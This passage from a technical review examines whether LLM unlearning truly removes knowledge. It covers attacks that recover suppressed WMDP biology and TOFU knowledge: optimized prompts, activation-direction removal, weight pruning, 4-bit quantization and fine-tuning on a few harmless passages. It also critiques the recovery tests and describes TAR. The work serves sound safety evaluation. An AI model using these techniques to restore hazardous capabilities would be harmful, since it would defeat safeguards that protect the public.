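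### Prompts that another model rewrites

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) automated the way a determined user rephrases a question after getting no answer. It used TOFU's smallest task, which has 40 questions about two invented authors. One language model wrote prompts in eight styles and rewrote those that failed. Another scored from 0 to 1 how much of the reference answer each response revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success.

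| | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU | Before unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget quality | 0.919 | 0.999 | 0.919 | 0.765 | – |
| Attack success | 72.8% | 74.7% | 75.3% | 84.3% | 87.5% |

The first three models are almost indistinguishable from a retrained one by forget quality, yet the attacks succeeded on them nearly as often as on the model that had unlearned nothing. The success rates are hard to interpret, though, because Gupta and colleagues give none for a model that never learned about these authors. The judge was also lenient, giving 0.739 to a response that got the occupations of both an author's parents wrong, and it agreed with a human checker in only seven of ten cases. In the paper's main example, SimNPO correctly names Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Al-Kuwaiti, which could be guessed from the name.

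Other examples are more convincing. The NPO model reproduced word for word a 27-word sentence about how one author's parents had influenced his writing, which it could hardly have guessed. The AltPO model named the literary prize that the other author had won. Some knowledge clearly survived, but a success rate of 75% does not mean that three quarters of it did.

The plainest style of prompt, which just asked the question and requested a full factual answer, worked 77.5% to 82.5% of the time, about as often as the elaborate ones. If those rates are even roughly right, the models fail in ordinary use, even without an attack.

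Gupta and colleagues also translated the questions into seven languages, without adversarial wording, and counted leaks in only 2.95% of responses. They identified leaks by word overlap with the reference answer and found none in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. A reply in Arabic would share hardly any words with an English reference answer, however much it revealed. Doshi and Stickland avoided this problem by using multiple-choice questions, since an option letter is the same in any language.

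### Optimized prompts

In the original RMU experiments, GCG, an automated search for a string that jailbreaks a model, failed. Łucki and colleagues adapted GCG to search for text that would stop the model from detecting a hazardous subject, because RMU disrupts the model once it detects one. They optimised the text on six WMDP biology questions and then placed it before every question in the biology set. Accuracy rose from 29.9% to 53.9% for RMU on Zephyr-7B, and from 29.5% to 46.0% for NPO. The model scored 64.4% before unlearning.

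A fixed piece of text does not change the weights, and text tuned on six questions cannot contain the answers to the other 1,267, so the knowledge must have come from the model. The result is more ambiguous for the query-only claim, because Łucki and colleagues found the text using the weights of both the unlearned and the original model, which a customer of a closed model would not have. But once somebody has found such text, anyone can paste it into a prompt. The experiment shows that a working prompt exists, but not how hard it would be to find one through the interface alone.

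It also does not establish how useful the recovered knowledge would be. The prompts that raised multiple-choice accuracy most did not necessarily restore the model's ability to hold a conversation. Other prompts did, but the model's answers were often wrong and overconfident.

Diamant and colleagues ran the same adapted search, along with two scripted conversational attacks that need no access to the weights. The table gives their biology results for Llama-3-8B, including the highest accuracy any of the three attacks reached. OrthoGrad is a method that removes the part of each unlearning step that would interfere with retained data.

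| Method | Plain questions | Highest under attack | Safe nearby questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 69.1% | – | 100% | 60.1% |
| RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 26% | 40.2% |
| ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 48% | 53.9% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 36% | 49.0% |
| SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 29% | 37.1% |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 38% | 53.8% |

On plain questions, RMU and SimNPO look equally good. Under attack, SimNPO gave back most of what it had seemed to forget, and RMU gave back almost nothing. But RMU also reduced the model to guessing on safe biology questions and cost it 20 points on MMLU. A model that can no longer do biology at all will resist attacks on its knowledge of dangerous biology, and that is a much less useful result than selective removal. (GPT-5.2 wrote the 100 safe biology questions, and no human biologist checked them. The original model answered all of them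 correctly, so they are at least answerable.)

RMU's 28.1% may also be too low. Both groups attacked the same downloadable copy of Zephyr with RMU. Łucki and colleagues raised its accuracy to 53.9%, but Diamant and colleagues, using the first group's published code, reached only 36.4%. If the same attack's results can differ that much between two laboratories, its failure on Llama is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. The highest score under attack is also not a true worst case, since Zephyr with SimNPO scored 45.6% on plain questions and at most 41.4% under attack.

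The two conversational attacks are the closest to what a customer could do, and they mostly failed. On Llama, neither raised any method's biology score above 26%. On Zephyr, one raised ELM's score to 54.1%. These results partly support the query-only claim for methods other than ELM, though nobody had adapted the attacks to the method under test.

### Compression of the weights

People who run a downloaded model on their own computer often compress it first, without meaning to attack it, by storing each weight in 4 or 8 bits instead of 16. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the one that proposed NPO) tested how this compression affects unlearned models. The models had unlearned MUSE's news articles and Harry Potter novels through gradient ascent or NPO, alone or with one of two retain terms. The methods with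 a retain term left an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge in place at full precision and 83% after 4-bit compression. Compression to 8 bits changed little.

The next table shows how much of the Harry Potter text the models could recite, as word overlap with the true continuation.

| Model | Full precision | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Retrained | 14.3 | 13.6 |
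| Gradient ascent, penalty for drift on retain set | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| NPO, penalty for drift on retain set | 12.4 | 70.9 |
| NPO, training on retain set | 0.4 | 66.0 |
| GradDiff | 0.0 | 17.9 |

The retrained model is the important control. Compression did not help it recite the novels, so the text that reappeared in the other models must have survived in their weights. GradDiff did far better than the rest on this test, but its score on questions about the books rose from 2.9 to 33.7, compared with 36.8 for the compressed original.

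Zhang and colleagues explain the effect by rounding. Compression to $N$ bits replaces each weight $w$ with the nearest multiple of a step $\Delta$:

$$Q(w) = \Delta\cdot\mathrm{Round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

If the largest weight in a group is 200, the step $\Delta$ is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. Unlearning methods use small learning rates to avoid harming the model, so they barely move each weight. If weights are spread evenly between multiples of $\Delta$, a change of size $\delta$ smaller than $\Delta$ alters the rounded value with probability $\delta/\Delta$. A change of 0.5 would then alter about 2% of the rounded weights at 4 bits and 32% at 8 bits, so most of the compressed weights are the same as they would be without unlearning.

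Compression also reversed much of the damage to knowledge the model was meant to keep. On the news articles, gradient ascent with a drift penalty had cut the score on retained knowledge from 55.2 to 23.1, and 4-bit compression raised it to 45.8. Both the forgetting and the damage apparently came from small changes to the model.

Compression doesn't always bring back forgotten text. In Dorna and colleagues' compression test on TOFU, word overlap and extraction strength rose little on average, perhaps because their tuning included larger changes to the weights. Zhang and colleagues also found that a larger learning rate, applied only to the parts of the network most involved in the forgotten text, largely prevented the recovery. But with GradDiff, this wiped out the model's score on a trivia test.

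For an open-weight model, compression counts against even the claim that unlearning holds up in ordinary use, because someone may download a 4-bit copy with no interest in the forgotten material. A company that compresses its own model to save money runs the same risk unless it repeats its tests on the compressed version.

### Reading and editing activations

Tests on a model's internal activations require access to its weights, so they bear on the weights claim. Łucki and colleagues first tried to read answers from intermediate layers by translating their activations directly into answer letters. For RMU, accuracy at the best layer was 31.8%, not much above guessing. Linear probes in the original RMU paper had also found almost nothing.

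Next they estimated the average direction in which unlearning had shifted the activations at each layer, and removed the component along that direction while the model ran. RMU's accuracy returned to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. This edit did not change the weights, and an average shift per layer is very unlikely to contain the answers to more than a thousand questions.

The two results are consistent. RMU disturbs a few fairly early layers, so the later ones receive noise and never compute the answer. A probe then finds no answer in the activations, even though the weights that would produce it are intact. A failed probe shows that the model isn't computing the answer at that moment, which is compatible with the knowledge being suppressed rather than removed. Li and colleagues offered their probes as support for the claim that even a jailbroken model would lack the knowledge,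 but the probes cannot support that claim.

Łucki and colleagues also deleted weights that mattered for hazardous text but not for general ability. Removing 0.9% of the weights in the RMU model raised its accuracy to 54.0%. Deleting weights cannot add knowledge of biology, so the remaining 99.1% must have already held it.

### Further training

The most powerful tests train the unlearned model again. Łucki and colleagues trained the RMU model on ten passages from the retain set, which excludes the hazardous material by design. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from 29.9% to 61.6%, and MMLU accuracy hardly changed. Ten harmless passages could not have taught the model a subject on which it had been guessing, so unlearning must have left at least some of the knowledge in place. With 1,000 such passages, all the models they tested recovered completely.

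In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2025), Hu, Fu and colleagues trained unlearned models on text that was loosely related to the target but didn't contain the answers. They assumed an attacker who could train the model, either with the weights or through a provider's fine-tuning service, and who had either public information or a limited part of the forget set. For WMDP, they wrote general paragraphs based on public articles as training text and tested the models with 70 questions without answer options. GPT-4 rated the responses from 1 to 10. Zephyr-7B averaged 5.9 before unlearning, 1.1 to 2.2 after unlearning with five methods, and 5.0 to 6.2 after the extra training. Part of that rise is probably restored fluency, because the unlearned models had been writing gibberish and the ratings rewarded relevance and good writing as well as correctness.

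Their test on Harry Potter is stronger evidence. They had a model memorise an excerpt, made it unlearn the excerpt, and then trained it on general facts about the characters. At each stage they gave the model the first half of a passage and measured how much its continuation overlapped with the true second half. With gradient ascent, the overlap was 0.84 before unlearning, 0.19 after unlearning, and 0.78 after the further training. With NPO, the further training raised the overlap from 0.03 to 0.72. The general facts included none of the novel's text, so that text must still have been in the weights.

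Hu and colleagues suggest a reason. The probability of a text is a product of one factor per token, each conditional on the tokens before it:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y|x) = \sum_{i} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \,|\, x, y_{<i})$$

Many unlearning losses push every factor down without necessarily breaking the associations between tokens. To test this, researchers trained a model on lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" recurred, then made it unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair. They then retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". If the pair had occurred seven times in the original lists, the model went back to writing "Mark" after "Anthony" in every test. With three occurrences it did so in 23% of tests, and with one it never did. Retraining on gibberish instead brought the pair back in only 9% of tests. Knowledge that appears often in the training data and is connected to many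 other things should therefore be the easiest to revive, and hazardous science fits that description better than an invented author's birthday.

Hu and colleagues' results also depended on how long unlearning ran and how they measured recovery. On TOFU, they trained the model on part of the forget set that never mentioned the missing book titles. This restored the titles in more than 70% of cases after brief unlearning, and less often after longer unlearning. After unlearning with RMU, multiple-choice accuracy came back easily, but they could not get the model to complete sentences correctly.

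### Training on some facts and testing on others

In most relearning tests, the training text may itself help the model answer the questions. Deeb and Roger designed their test to rule this out. They had Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of facts, such as the years of unrelated events in the twentieth century, then trained it on 628 of them and tested it on the other 157. Knowing some of these facts is very little help in guessing the others, so if the model gets the 157 right, it must have known them already.

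They ran the test on historical dates, on MMLU subjects grouped to have little in common, and on a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The unlearning methods were GradDiff, RMU and training on wrong answers, each at a strength that cost at most 5% of retained accuracy. They report a recovery rate:

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after training}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same training}}$$

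The recovery rate was at least 88% for everything the model had learned in pretraining. Correct guesses count towards this rate. If the original model scored 70%, a model with no knowledge left would get 25% right by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, which is still most of the way from 25% back to 70%.

Researchers sometimes attribute weak unlearning to the need to preserve the model's other knowledge. Deeb and Roger tested that explanation by making RMU so aggressive that accuracy fell to 25% on questions about facts the model was meant to keep. Training on some of the dates still recovered most of the others, so RMU had not removed them.

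Two controls show that the test works. In one, the researchers trained a model on a set of invented birthdays, then trained it to hide them. Its accuracy on the birthdays was 98% before the second training, 35% after it, and 83% after the recovery test. In the other, they ran the test on a model that had never been trained on the birthdays, and its accuracy reached at most 31.2%.

The results differed for facts that the model had learned in a recent round of fine-tuning. When the model unlearned invented birthdays, the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but fell below 35% for the other two methods, roughly what guessing would give. Those two methods may have removed the facts, but Deeb and Roger point out that a method could also pass the test by hiding each fact in a different part of the network. Although they tried only one dataset of this kind, the result fits the other evidence that recently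 taught facts are easier to remove, and it is a reason to discount a good recovery result on TOFU.

### Eight methods under eleven attacks

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared the main levels of access on a single model. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using WMDP's biology material, and attacked each resulting model in eleven ways. Five attacks used only prompts, and six altered activations or weights, including by further training. The last column shows scores on MT-Bench, a test of written conversation, on a scale from 0 to 1.

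| Method | Plain questions | Best prompt attack | Best attack on activations or weights | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
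| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.78 |

The best prompt attack added at most 14 points for any method. Changing activations or weights added at least 31 for every method except TAR, which was one of the methods built to withstand further training, and the TAR model could barely write. The contrast was clearest for representation rerouting, which pushes activations on hazardous text away from their original values. It had the best balance of forgetting and usefulness, and prompts added only two points, but changing activations or weights added 40. Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning could undo the unlearning within 16 steps. Some of that fine-tuning used the forget set, so a little of the gain may be new learning.

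They also argue that companies with closed models should run these tests. Across the 65 versions they attacked, those that recovered removed knowledge after further training tended to reveal it in response to prompts too, and further training generally recovered more than the best prompt did. Developers cannot foresee next year's jailbreaks, but they could use a short fine-tuning test as a pessimistic estimate of how much those jailbreaks might recover. Passing the test would be decent evidence that people who can only query the model cannot recover the knowledge. None of the eight methods produced a model that passed and could still hold a conversation.

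### Suppression by unlearning and by refusal

Suppressing knowledge may be enough if the suppression is hard enough to undo, and Deeb and Roger accept that safety might not strictly require removal. Unlearning then has to suppress knowledge better than refusal training, which companies already use. To compare the two, Łucki and colleagues used direct preference optimization, the chatbot-training method that NPO adapts, to train Zephyr-7B to prefer refusals on questions drawn from the WMDP papers, so that the refusal training covered the same subjects as the unlearning. They scored every model by the option letter it rated most probable, so a refusal could not hide the model's knowledge.

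| Test (WMDP biology unless stated) | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Optimized prompt | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Reading activations | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Editing activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Deleting weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Training on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Training on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
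| MMLU, without any attack | 57.1% | 52.1% | 49.7% |

Łucki and colleagues conclude that existing unlearning methods are no different from safety training. RMU was if anything weaker, since it did worse than refusal training on every recovery test except reading activations, though it lowered the model's MMLU score by only one point, while refusal training lowered it by more than eight. NPO did better than refusal training on all six recovery tests, by 3 to 10 points, and the researchers see signs of deeper unlearning there. But it lowered the MMLU score by six points, and 1,000 harmless passages were enough to bring back the model's knowledge too.

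The refusal training was narrower than a company's, and the researchers trained only one model with it and one with NPO, so small differences between the columns mean little. The optimized-prompt row matters most for a company that keeps its weights private, and the three models' results in that row are within eight points of one another.

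## Whether recovery tests are themselves sound

A recovery test can itself give the model the answers, a fault known as information injection. Further training adds information to the weights and an optimized prompt adds information to the input, so correct answers afterwards may come from the test.

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), Feng, Xu and colleagues argue that flaws in these evaluations cast doubt on much of the evidence that unlearning is shallow. They tested few unlearning methods, and only on academic benchmarks. They present their results as proof that the flaws exist, which is a narrower claim than the one in their title.

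### What further training can teach

In their first experiment, Feng and colleagues produced ten multiple-choice questions about each of TOFU's 200 invented authors. They trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of these 2,000 questions and tested it on others. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU, so its original training could not have covered these authors, but its accuracy on the held-out questions still rose significantly. In an unlearned model, the same rise would have looked like recovered knowledge.

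They attribute the gain to spurious correlations in TOFU, which is plausible because one language model wrote all the author biographies to a common plan. But a small model may also have learned how to answer multiple-choice questions. The split between training and test questions could matter too. Feng and colleagues write as though each question were about a different person, but there are ten per author. If they drew the 500 training questions at random instead of splitting them by author, about 92% of the remaining questions would share an author with at least one training question. Whatever the cause, accuracy after training means little without knowing how well a model that lacks the knowledge does after the same training.

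This criticism applies less to the relearning tests on RMU. Łucki and colleagues trained their RMU model on ten plain passages and then tested it with multiple-choice questions, so the training did not teach it the test format. However, they used multiple-choice training data for their NPO and refusal-trained models, which makes those results more open to the criticism.

Feng and colleagues also misreport one of these results. They write that the RMU model's accuracy on WMDP biology rose from 29.9% to 62.4% after training on five examples from the retain set. The table in Łucki and colleagues' paper lists 62.4% for five forget-set examples and 61.6% for ten retain-set examples. Training on the forget set could teach the model some of the answers, because that set contains papers from which the questions were drawn. However, five abstracts cannot contain many of them, and the rise to 62.4%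 amounts to more than 400 additional correct answers. The retain-set result is still the better evidence, and it supports Feng and colleagues' point that very little retain data undoes RMU.

### What an optimized prompt can carry

Feng and colleagues' second target is the optimized prompt that raised the RMU model's accuracy to 53.9%. They estimate whether such a prompt could encode the answers. WMDP's biology set has just under 1,300 questions with four options each, so specifying one answer takes $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. The prompt has 100 tokens from a vocabulary of about 32,000.

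$$\text{needed: } 1300 \times 2 \times 0.55 \approx 1430 \text{ bits}, \qquad \text{available: } 100 \times \log_2 32000 \approx 1500 \text{ bits}$$

They conclude that the prompt may already contain enough information to produce the correct answers.

The first figure is actually too high, because a model gets a quarter of the answers right by guessing. If the four options are equally likely, the least information per question that allows an accuracy of $p$ is

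$$R(p) = 2 - h(p) - (1-p)\log_2 3$$

where $h$ is the same entropy function as in Fano's inequality. At $p = 0.55$ this is about 0.29 bits, or 380 bits for the whole set. The prompt therefore has far more room than it needs.

But a change to a model can have enough capacity to store the answers without containing them. Łucki and colleagues also restored the RMU model's accuracy by removing one average direction from the activations at each layer. Zephyr-7B has 32 layers, and each direction has 4,096 numbers, so the directions could hold the entire answer key hundreds of times over, yet nobody would conclude from this that they contain it.

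The prompt could have got the answers from the questions it was optimized on or from the original model. Łucki and colleagues optimized it on six questions, whose answers amount to at most 12 bits. The search also favoured prompts that made the unlearned model's activations resemble those of the original, which knew most of the answers, so the small number of questions does not quite rule out that the prompt supplied answers. But the search used the original model's activations and output only on those six questions, and these would reveal next to nothing about the other 1,267.

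Łucki and colleagues ran a version of the activation test that avoids this problem. They estimated the directions from the unlearned model alone, by comparing its activations on hazardous questions with those on harmless text. The RMU model's accuracy rose to 52.5% when the harmless text was Wikipedia articles and to 54.6% when it was MMLU questions, compared with 64.9% when they used the original model to estimate the directions. This version used no model with intact knowledge, so the recovered knowledge was almost certainly in the RMU model's own weights.

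To support their estimate, Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP biology test until it overfitted, then optimized a prompt on that model using seven of the questions. When they put the prompt before every question, the accuracy of the original model, without the extra training, rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

Feng and colleagues show that a prompt tuned on a handful of questions can raise a model's score on the whole test by 14 points even when the model has unlearned nothing. They don't show that the prompt supplied answers, because it may instead have helped the ordinary model use knowledge it hadn't shown on plain questions. They could have checked this by optimizing a second prompt on the ordinary model. If that prompt had worked equally well, the memorised answers would have been irrelevant. They could also have overfitted a model on wrong answers and tested whether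 its prompt made the ordinary model more likely to give those answers. They report neither comparison.

Even if their prompt did carry answers, it came from a model trained on the test itself, and Łucki and colleagues' experiment used no such model. When Diamant and colleagues ran the same kind of search on a Llama model unlearned with RMU, its accuracy rose by only three points on biology and not at all on cybersecurity. If optimized prompts routinely carried answers, the gains would probably have been larger, although this model was badly damaged and might not have been able to use the answers.

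Diamant and colleagues observed injection in another test, PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites prompts to get an answer out of another. In one case, the question asked which of four substances is not a component of a common vaccine, and the rewritten prompt began by naming the correct answer. They fixed this by checking whether the target model was only repeating a fact from the prompt. But the rewriting model also gave indirect clues, which they could not reliably filter out, so they dropped PAIR from the benchmark. Any recovery test in which another model writes the prompts needs a similar check.

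### Answer letters and written answers

Feng and colleagues also object that recovery depends on the answer format. With an optimized prompt, accuracy was 53.9% when they took the most probable answer letter, but 26.3% when the model had to write its answer. They say we therefore can't conclude that the information is really in the model.

On a test of this size, a model that guesses will nearly always score within three points of 25%, so a model that scores 53.9% must be getting information from somewhere, however badly it does in another format. It is also unclear whether the 26.3% score in the other format is low. Guessing would give about that score if the model could see the four options, but if it could not, guessing would score close to zero and 26.3% would be a substantial recovery.

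They found a similar difference after further training. Scored by answer letter, the unlearned models largely returned to the original accuracy. The second way of scoring ignores the letters and picks the option whose text is most probable per token:

$$\arg\max_{a}\; \frac{1}{|a|}\log \Pr(a\,|\,q)$$

Here $q$ is the question and $|a|$ is the length of option $a$. On this measure, accuracy did not recover in the same way, particularly for NPO. An attacker has little use for a model that can pick the right letter but cannot explain anything, so measuring recovery by letter choice can overstate what an attacker gains, even when it accurately reflects what the weights contain.

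Another of Feng and colleagues' tests partly protects against injection. The adversarial compression ratio divides the length of a text by the length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it, so a prompt that spells out the answer gets a low score. For written answers to 100 biology questions, the median ratio was 2.50 for the original model, 1.58 after NPO and 1.25 after RMU. But when they counted how often a prompt of limited length produced the right answer for the same questions, the NPO model did better than the original, so the verdict on NPO depended on how they summarised the results.

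### Controls that separate recovery from teaching

The simplest control is to train the unlearned model on text unrelated to the forgotten subject. Łucki and colleagues used Wikipedia articles for this purpose, alongside the forget and retain sets, with between 5 and 1,000 examples of each. Doshi and Stickland restored their Llama model's original accuracy in biology by training it on general web text. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) uses real-world facts that appear in neither the forget set nor the retain set. Training on them raised the score of a model unlearned with a variant of NPO from 15% to 58%. Unrelated text that brings the knowledge back is unlikely to have taught it, though a failure to bring it back may only mean that the text was a weak attack.

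A recovery test can use a stronger attack if its facts cannot be inferred from one another, as in Deeb and Roger's test. Deeb and Roger had to filter WMDP before using it, because some of its questions relied on the same piece of information and others tested skills rather than facts. Their control model scored 31.2% on the invented birthdays, which is about what guessing would produce. They took the best result over six learning rates and six passes through the data, with 157 test questions per run. The best of 36 sets of random guesses on that many questions would be expected to score a little over 30%.

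This check covered only the birthdays, whereas Deeb and Roger's main result concerns facts from pretraining. There is no version of Llama 3 that never learned those facts to use as a control. Training on some date questions could in principle help a model answer others without knowing the facts, for instance if the right year tended to be the middle option. A weaker model that initially guesses on the same questions could serve as a substitute control, much as Phi-1.5 did for TOFU.

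A third control is to compare how fast the unlearned model relearns with how fast a retrained model learns, as Dorna and colleagues did on TOFU. Deeb and Roger object that a number of training steps means little without that comparison. *UNO* (2025) makes this comparison for image generators, giving each model 20 examples of the forgotten class and 50 training updates. On CelebA (celebrity photographs), every unlearned model then produced more images of the forgotten class than the retrained model did, which suggests that traces had survived. On MNIST (handwritten digits), every unlearned model produced fewer. That isn't ideal either, because a model that had never seen the digit would have learned it at the normal speed. Each result comes from a single run. *SoK* (2026) also compares models with a retrained one after a recovery attack, and finds that the models from every method except ordinary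 fine-tuning differ significantly from it.

### One attack budget for every method

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, gave every unlearned model the same relearning test. TRIAGE is mainly a way of measuring how unlearning changes a model internally. For a set of texts $C$ and a parameter $\theta_i$, it averages the squared gradient of the training loss $L$:

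$$F_i(C;\theta) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\left(\frac{\partial L(x;\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

A large value means the model's predictions on those texts are sensitive to that parameter. Ataee and Triantafillou measure how much unlearning shifts these values on the forget set, on harmless text from the same field, and on Wikipedia articles. They then sort the models into four classes.

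- **No-op:** almost nothing has shifted.
- **Partially localized:** the shift is larger on the forget set than on its neighbours.
- **Collateral dominant:** the neighbouring texts have shifted at least as much as the forget set.
- **Globally destructive:** the shift on Wikipedia text is at least three quarters of the larger of the other two.

For RMU on Llama-3.1-8B, the shifts were 7.1% on the forget set, 6.0% on neighbouring text and 0.2% on Wikipedia. Ataee and Triantafillou caution that such a shift does not prove removal.

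The relearning test trained each model on 50 forget-set documents for five passes, at a learning rate from the low end of the usual range. The table shows WMDP accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over biology and cybersecurity, in percentage points. The losses are calculated from the published accuracies. The last column shows accuracy on MMLU subjects outside the targeted fields. This accuracy was 65.7% before unlearning. Adaptive-RMU is a variant of RMU, and LoKU+FILA uses a similar sensitivity measure to decide where to start changing the model.

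| Method | Lost in unlearning | Regained in the test | Other MMLU subjects, before the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 27.6 | 27.4 | 64.7% |
| Adaptive-RMU | 30.8 | 30.2 | 61.4% |
| NPO | 16.8 | 15.9 | 62.9% |
| SimNPO | 18.3 | 17.3 | 60.8% |
| DPO | 5.3 | 5.9 | 64.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 31.4 | 0.0 | 26.8% |
| GradDiff | 31.4 | 0.2 | 24.0% |
| LoKU+FILA | 33.6 | 1.2 | 25.3% |

Ataee and Triantafillou measure recovery by the points a model regains. All five models that were still usable after unlearning regained nearly everything they had lost, or slightly more. DPO looks the most robust of the five methods on this measure because it had removed little and so had little to regain, while Adaptive-RMU looks the least robust. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) points out that such gains are hard to interpret when models start from different accuracies. It takes models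 with nearly equal accuracy on the forget set and compares their accuracy on held-out questions after relearning.

The same problem affects the correlation of 0.65 that Ataee and Triantafillou report between the internal shift on the forget set and the points regained. Both tend to be larger when unlearning has changed the model more, so the correlation is weak evidence of how well the knowledge was hidden.

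A test with a fixed budget takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but it may not be equally strong against every method, since the best learning rate can differ between models. Ataee and Triantafillou tried only one attack strength. They acknowledge that a stronger attack would recover more, and they limit their claim to how the models rank. But when five models all return to about their original accuracy, the test cannot show in which one the knowledge was best hidden. Testing at several budgets, including smaller ones, might have separated them.

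Small gains are also ambiguous. The last three models in the table regained almost nothing because they could no longer answer questions on any subject. Three others, unlearned with ATU, Obliviate and RSV, had lost almost nothing, so they had little to regain. TRIAGE helps distinguish these cases from real resistance, though a model that can no longer answer questions on any subject can still recover. For example, gradient ascent left Zephyr-7B with about 25% accuracy on both hazardous and general questions, but the relearning test restored 16.5 points.

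The three models that lost almost nothing also provide a control for injection, although Ataee and Triantafillou do not use them that way. The ATU model got 385 of the 1,273 biology questions wrong. Training on the 50 documents gave it only about nine more correct answers, so the documents taught it very little. The same training gave the RMU model about 465 more. The questions the ATU model missed may have been harder to learn, but that can hardly explain so large a difference.

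### What positive and negative results prove

A positive result is convincing when, after the same attack, the unlearned model does clearly better than a model that never had the knowledge. If no such model exists, the tester has to show that the attack's training text or prompt could not have supplied the answers. One convincing positive result refutes the claim that a method removed the knowledge from that model. It sets a minimum for how much of the knowledge survived, but doesn't show that the model can explain that knowledge or that an attacker with fewer resources could have recovered it.

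By this standard, the case against RMU holds, because it relies on small amounts of harmless text and on edits that used only the unlearned model. The optimized prompt is somewhat weaker evidence, since nobody tried it on a model without the knowledge. Feng and colleagues' criticism most weakens relearning tests on TOFU that lack a retrained model for comparison.

A negative result shows only that one attack, at one strength, failed on one model. It carries more weight if the same attack succeeds on a model known to contain similar hidden facts, as in Deeb and Roger's test with hidden birthdays. It also carries more weight if the unlearned model still works well on neighbouring subjects. The attack also has to suit the model. Feng and colleagues retrained two models, one that had unlearned from multiple-choice questions and one that had unlearned from full texts. Both tended to need fewer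 examples to recover the knowledge when the new data was in the format used for unlearning. A tester who picked the other format could have stopped too early and reported that the knowledge was gone.

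## Methods built to withstand further training

After relearning tests reversed the effects of most of the well-known methods, several groups began designing methods to withstand such tests. Their papers make a version of the weights claim, supported mainly by a failed attack.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed TAR (tampering attack resistance), which trains a model against simulated attackers. They assume that a real attacker has the weights and can fine-tune them for, say, 500 steps, but can't spend a significant fraction of what the original training cost.

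TAR starts with an ordinary safeguard that pushes activations on hazardous text towards random vectors, much as RMU does. The researchers then repeat a cycle 750 times. They fine-tune copies of the current model for 64 steps, as an attacker might, and measure a loss $L_{TR}$ on the attacked copies. They work out which change to the copies' weights would lower that loss, and make the change to the unattacked model instead. A second term preserves general ability:

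$$\min_\theta \;\; \lambda_{TR}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{TR}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The method treats each attack as a fixed shift of the weights, because an exact calculation would have to trace the effect of every weight through all 64 steps of the attack.

For $L_{TR}$, Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by rewarding high entropy, meaning uncertainty about the next token, than by using the obvious choice, the attacker's own training loss with its sign reversed. With the reversed loss, the model's loss exploded for the first few steps of an attack and then fell as usual, whereas rewarding entropy kept the attacker's loss high for the whole simulated attack.

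They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, which ran for 500 steps by default. The table shows the biosecurity results.

| Method | WMDP biology | After the attacks, on average | Unrelated MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| LLMU | 29.9% | 61.3% | 65.5% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

After the attacks, models trained with TAR still scored within four points of random guessing on chemistry and cybersecurity, but TAR also lowered scores on unrelated MMLU subjects by an average of 10.6 points. Tamirisa and colleagues also report that TAR was less reliable against fine-tuning that trains only a small number of weights, and against some learning rates not used in its training.

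### Re-running the published tests

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the original tests of the released TAR model for biosecurity with small changes. They did the same for RepNoise, which pushes a model's activations on harmful requests towards noise to make its refusals harder to remove by fine-tuning. An earlier version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps, and the RepNoise paper reported that its model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues mostly used attacks that the TAR and RepNoise papers said the defences could withstand.

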